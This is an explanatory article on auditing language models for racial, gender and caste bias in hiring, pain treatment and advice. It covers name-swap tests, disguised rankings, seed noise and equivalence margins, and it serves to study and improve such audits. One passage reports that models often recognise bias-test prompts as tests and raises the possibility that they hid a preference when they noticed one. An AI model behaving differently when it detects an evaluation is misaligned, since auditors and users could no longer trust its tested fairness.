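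Karvonen and Marks also tested the edits on résumés without names. They added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. This produced racial gaps of up to 7.6 points, which the edits greatly reduced. That suggests the models were responding partly to what the university implied about race, not just to its prestige. The evidence is indirect, because a direction learned from names and other demographic cues may also capture correlated traits such as social class.

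### When a model can see the test

Applications that differ only in a name are easy to recognize as a test. In one version of Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking task, the models ranked four copies of the same profile, each with a name associated with a different race. The instructions allowed ties, and the models tied all four candidates every time.

The models also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between profiles that differed in race don't necessarily mean that the models were perfectly fair, or that they noticed the test and hid a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the hobby and neighbourhood requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, about as often as for the sets that differed in race. Since otherwise identical profiles and recognition of a test always occurred together, the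 experiment can't show which one caused the ties.

In either case, the ties are weak evidence about real decisions, because employers rarely receive four copies of the same résumé. Prediction equivalence still holds here, but it would hold for any model that ranks identical qualifications equally, even one that uses race to choose between candidates with different strengths. A model given one application at a time cannot detect duplicates, although the prompt may still look artificial.

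In a pilot for their audit of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) included the patient's own pain rating in each case and asked four models how severe the pain was. Two of the models always repeated the patient's number, so their answers could not depend on race or sex. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before running the main tests.

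Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this by disguising the comparison. They put four profiles of different quality in each list and rotated the names, so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single list looks like a comparison of identical people. They also made placebo lists, in which all the names came from the same group.

The disguise seems to have worked, although the measured detection rate depends on the question format. In a multiple-choice question about the purpose of the request, the models labeled 70% of the disguised lists as fairness tests. They also labeled 74% of the placebo lists that way, though these contained no demographic comparison, so the question probably suggested the answer. When the question was open-ended, only 2% of the models' answers mentioned fairness or bias.

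If testers disguise a paired test by giving the candidates different qualifications, the model should rank them differently, so testers can no longer treat an unequal result as a failure. An effect of race shows only in the average over many balanced lists, and a mistake in the balancing can create a false effect. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording the instructions had shifted ratings by 0.32 points against Black applicants. But the two groups had rated different applications, and when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

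### Asking the same question twice

A language model can answer two identical requests differently, much as a pipeline retrained with a new seed can change its predictions. A tester can measure this variation in a language model without training anything.

Young and Matthews wrote medical cases that were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or signalled with a name. They compared the models' answers for each patient with those for a White man. The table shows how often one of the models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), changed its decision about recommending a strong opioid when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex.

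| What changed between the two requests | Different decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | 17.9% |
| Only the patient's race or sex | 5.7% |
| Both | 19.3% |

A tester who ignored the seed would find that almost a fifth of the pairs broke the rule of equal outputs, and that nearly as many identical requests did too. Fixing the seed removes much of this noise, but not every provider allows it, and it made little difference for half of the configurations that accepted a seed.

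In the larger part of the study, 24 configurations of 17 models answered these cases and 50 more written by a clinician. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this part was significant after a correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a more lenient correction within each configuration, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or more opioids. Six of the cases were too few to reveal much on their own, because even if all six cases had pointed in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.031, which is not significant after a correction for seven comparisons.

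Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. When race and sex were stated, the models recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6% to 93% of responses. The highest rate came from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which had given identical pain ratings to all patients with the same case in the first part of the study. The clinician's reference answer was the low dose in all 50 cases, although a higher dose may sometimes be appropriate. Treating patients equally is not evidence that a model recommends the right dose.

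### Summaries that vary without favouring a group

Some employers use one model to summarise a résumé and another to judge it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés with four models. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

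Changing the name left the facts largely the same, but sometimes changed the emphasis of the fourth sentence. In one pair about a chief executive's job, one version described the applicant's "ability to direct staff", while the other simply listed staff management among the applicant's strengths.

To see whether such changes could affect a decision, the researchers asked two models to score each applicant's fit for the job. If k of the eight names reach the score needed to pass, the share of name pairs with different decisions is

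k(8 − k) / 28

If only one of eight names passes, 7 of the 28 possible pairs of names have different outcomes, or 25%. The table shows the average share when applicants needed a score of 6 out of 10 to pass, using summaries written by Google's Gemma model.

| What the judge saw | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
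| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges scored the original résumés, some groups received consistently higher scores than others. When they scored only the fourth sentence of the summary, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant differences between groups and Gemma showed negligible ones, but more decisions depended on the name. An audit of average gaps would therefore have passed the version with the least stable individual decisions. However, an employer would probably use the whole summary, and decisions based on it were only slightly less stable than those based on the résumé with one judge and slightly more stable with the other.

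This instability does not by itself show a violation of counterfactual fairness, although Nghiem and colleagues conclude that it does because changing only the name changes the score. Counterfactual fairness compares the distributions of predictions, while the formula above also counts differences that would occur between two runs with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the fourth sentence, a new seed with the same name also did. Most of these résumés were therefore sensitive to any small change, not just to a change of race or gender.

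Employers can run each résumé twice under the same name and send it to a person if the results differ sharply. This check takes only one extra run per résumé, requires neither the applicant's race nor a ground-truth label, and would catch roughly three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a change of name.

Roy and colleagues found similar instability with Indian surnames. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes and other surnames. But one model scored otherwise identical résumés at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers chose this pair after seeing the results, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the gap illustrates how far scores can vary but is not evidence of caste bias.

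### What else a name signals

Swapping a name also changes whatever else the reader associates with it, so Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might be reacting to social class. They compared callback rates for individual first names with the education of mothers who chose those names for their babies, and found little relationship.

An audit's results can also depend on which individual names it happens to use. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 rated patients from other groups 0.13 points higher on average than a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than one named Todd Walsh. Auditors who used Greg Baker as the only White man might have attributed the 0.13-point difference to race or sex.

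*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the effect of class directly with Chilean surnames. Eight models estimated how likely people with different surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Seven gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. Rare surnames without elite associations did not produce the same estimates, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

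The models then scored matched applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Elite surnames had almost no effect in five models, and the results for the other three were too imprecise to rule out a small effect. A model can therefore associate a name with class without using that association in its decisions, so an auditor has to test the decisions rather than only ask the model what a name suggests.

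Names are also only one way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million prompts: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement of the user's race or gender. Three models gave advice about health, salaries and the law, on questions where race and gender should not have changed the answer.

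Different cues often led to opposite conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with one cue and less favourable answers with another, with intervals that did not overlap. The result for gender was the same. The direction of the gap found with a single cue differed from the direction found with most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority could be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement between audits, not their error rate.

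Part of the reason is that models may not infer the user's race from the cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time when it used distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time when it used earlier conversations. An audit may therefore find no difference between Black and White names because the model usually didn't connect the names with race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not measure whether models made this connection.

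A cue can also affect the answer without signalling race. The model OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, but the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Rewriting a question in a dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and models may respond to those directly. That could still disadvantage people who speak the dialect, but calling it the effect of race would misdescribe the mechanism.

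Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each cue changes. Averaging the results would hide differences between cues. Each cue is a separate intervention, so an employer who wants to know how names affect a model's output needs a test with names, regardless of the results for dialects.

### Making a null result informative

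An audit that finds no significant difference may be too weak to detect one that exists. Testers can check for this by adding a known disparity to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of several sizes in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 (interval 0.33 to 0.62) and one of 0.10 at 0.08 (interval −0.07 to 0.22). The second interval includes zero, so the analysis could not distinguish the smaller disparity from no disparity. This check shows that the audit would have found a large bias, but it does not show that the audit would have found one as small as those in dispute.

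An equivalence margin deals with small effects more directly. Before looking at the results, the tester chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The tester then declares the groups equivalent only if the whole plausible range of differences, usually a 90% interval, lies inside that margin. An imprecise study fails this test because its interval is too wide, even though it would easily pass a test that only required no significant difference.

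Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest gap in the earlier charitable-aid benchmark. Their first estimate for hiring was too imprecise to exclude a gap that large. After adding 12,000 places in disguised lists, they ruled out any penalty above 0.052 places. For lending and triage, they ruled out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible in both.

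In the pain audit, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. For the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. The results for how often a model offered an opioid were less certain, with only 170 of the 238 differences equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points and 229 within 10.

Statistics cannot determine how wide the margin should be. With a 10-point margin, GPT-3.5 would have passed the hiring audit, even though its 2.12-point gap was about the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among large American employers.
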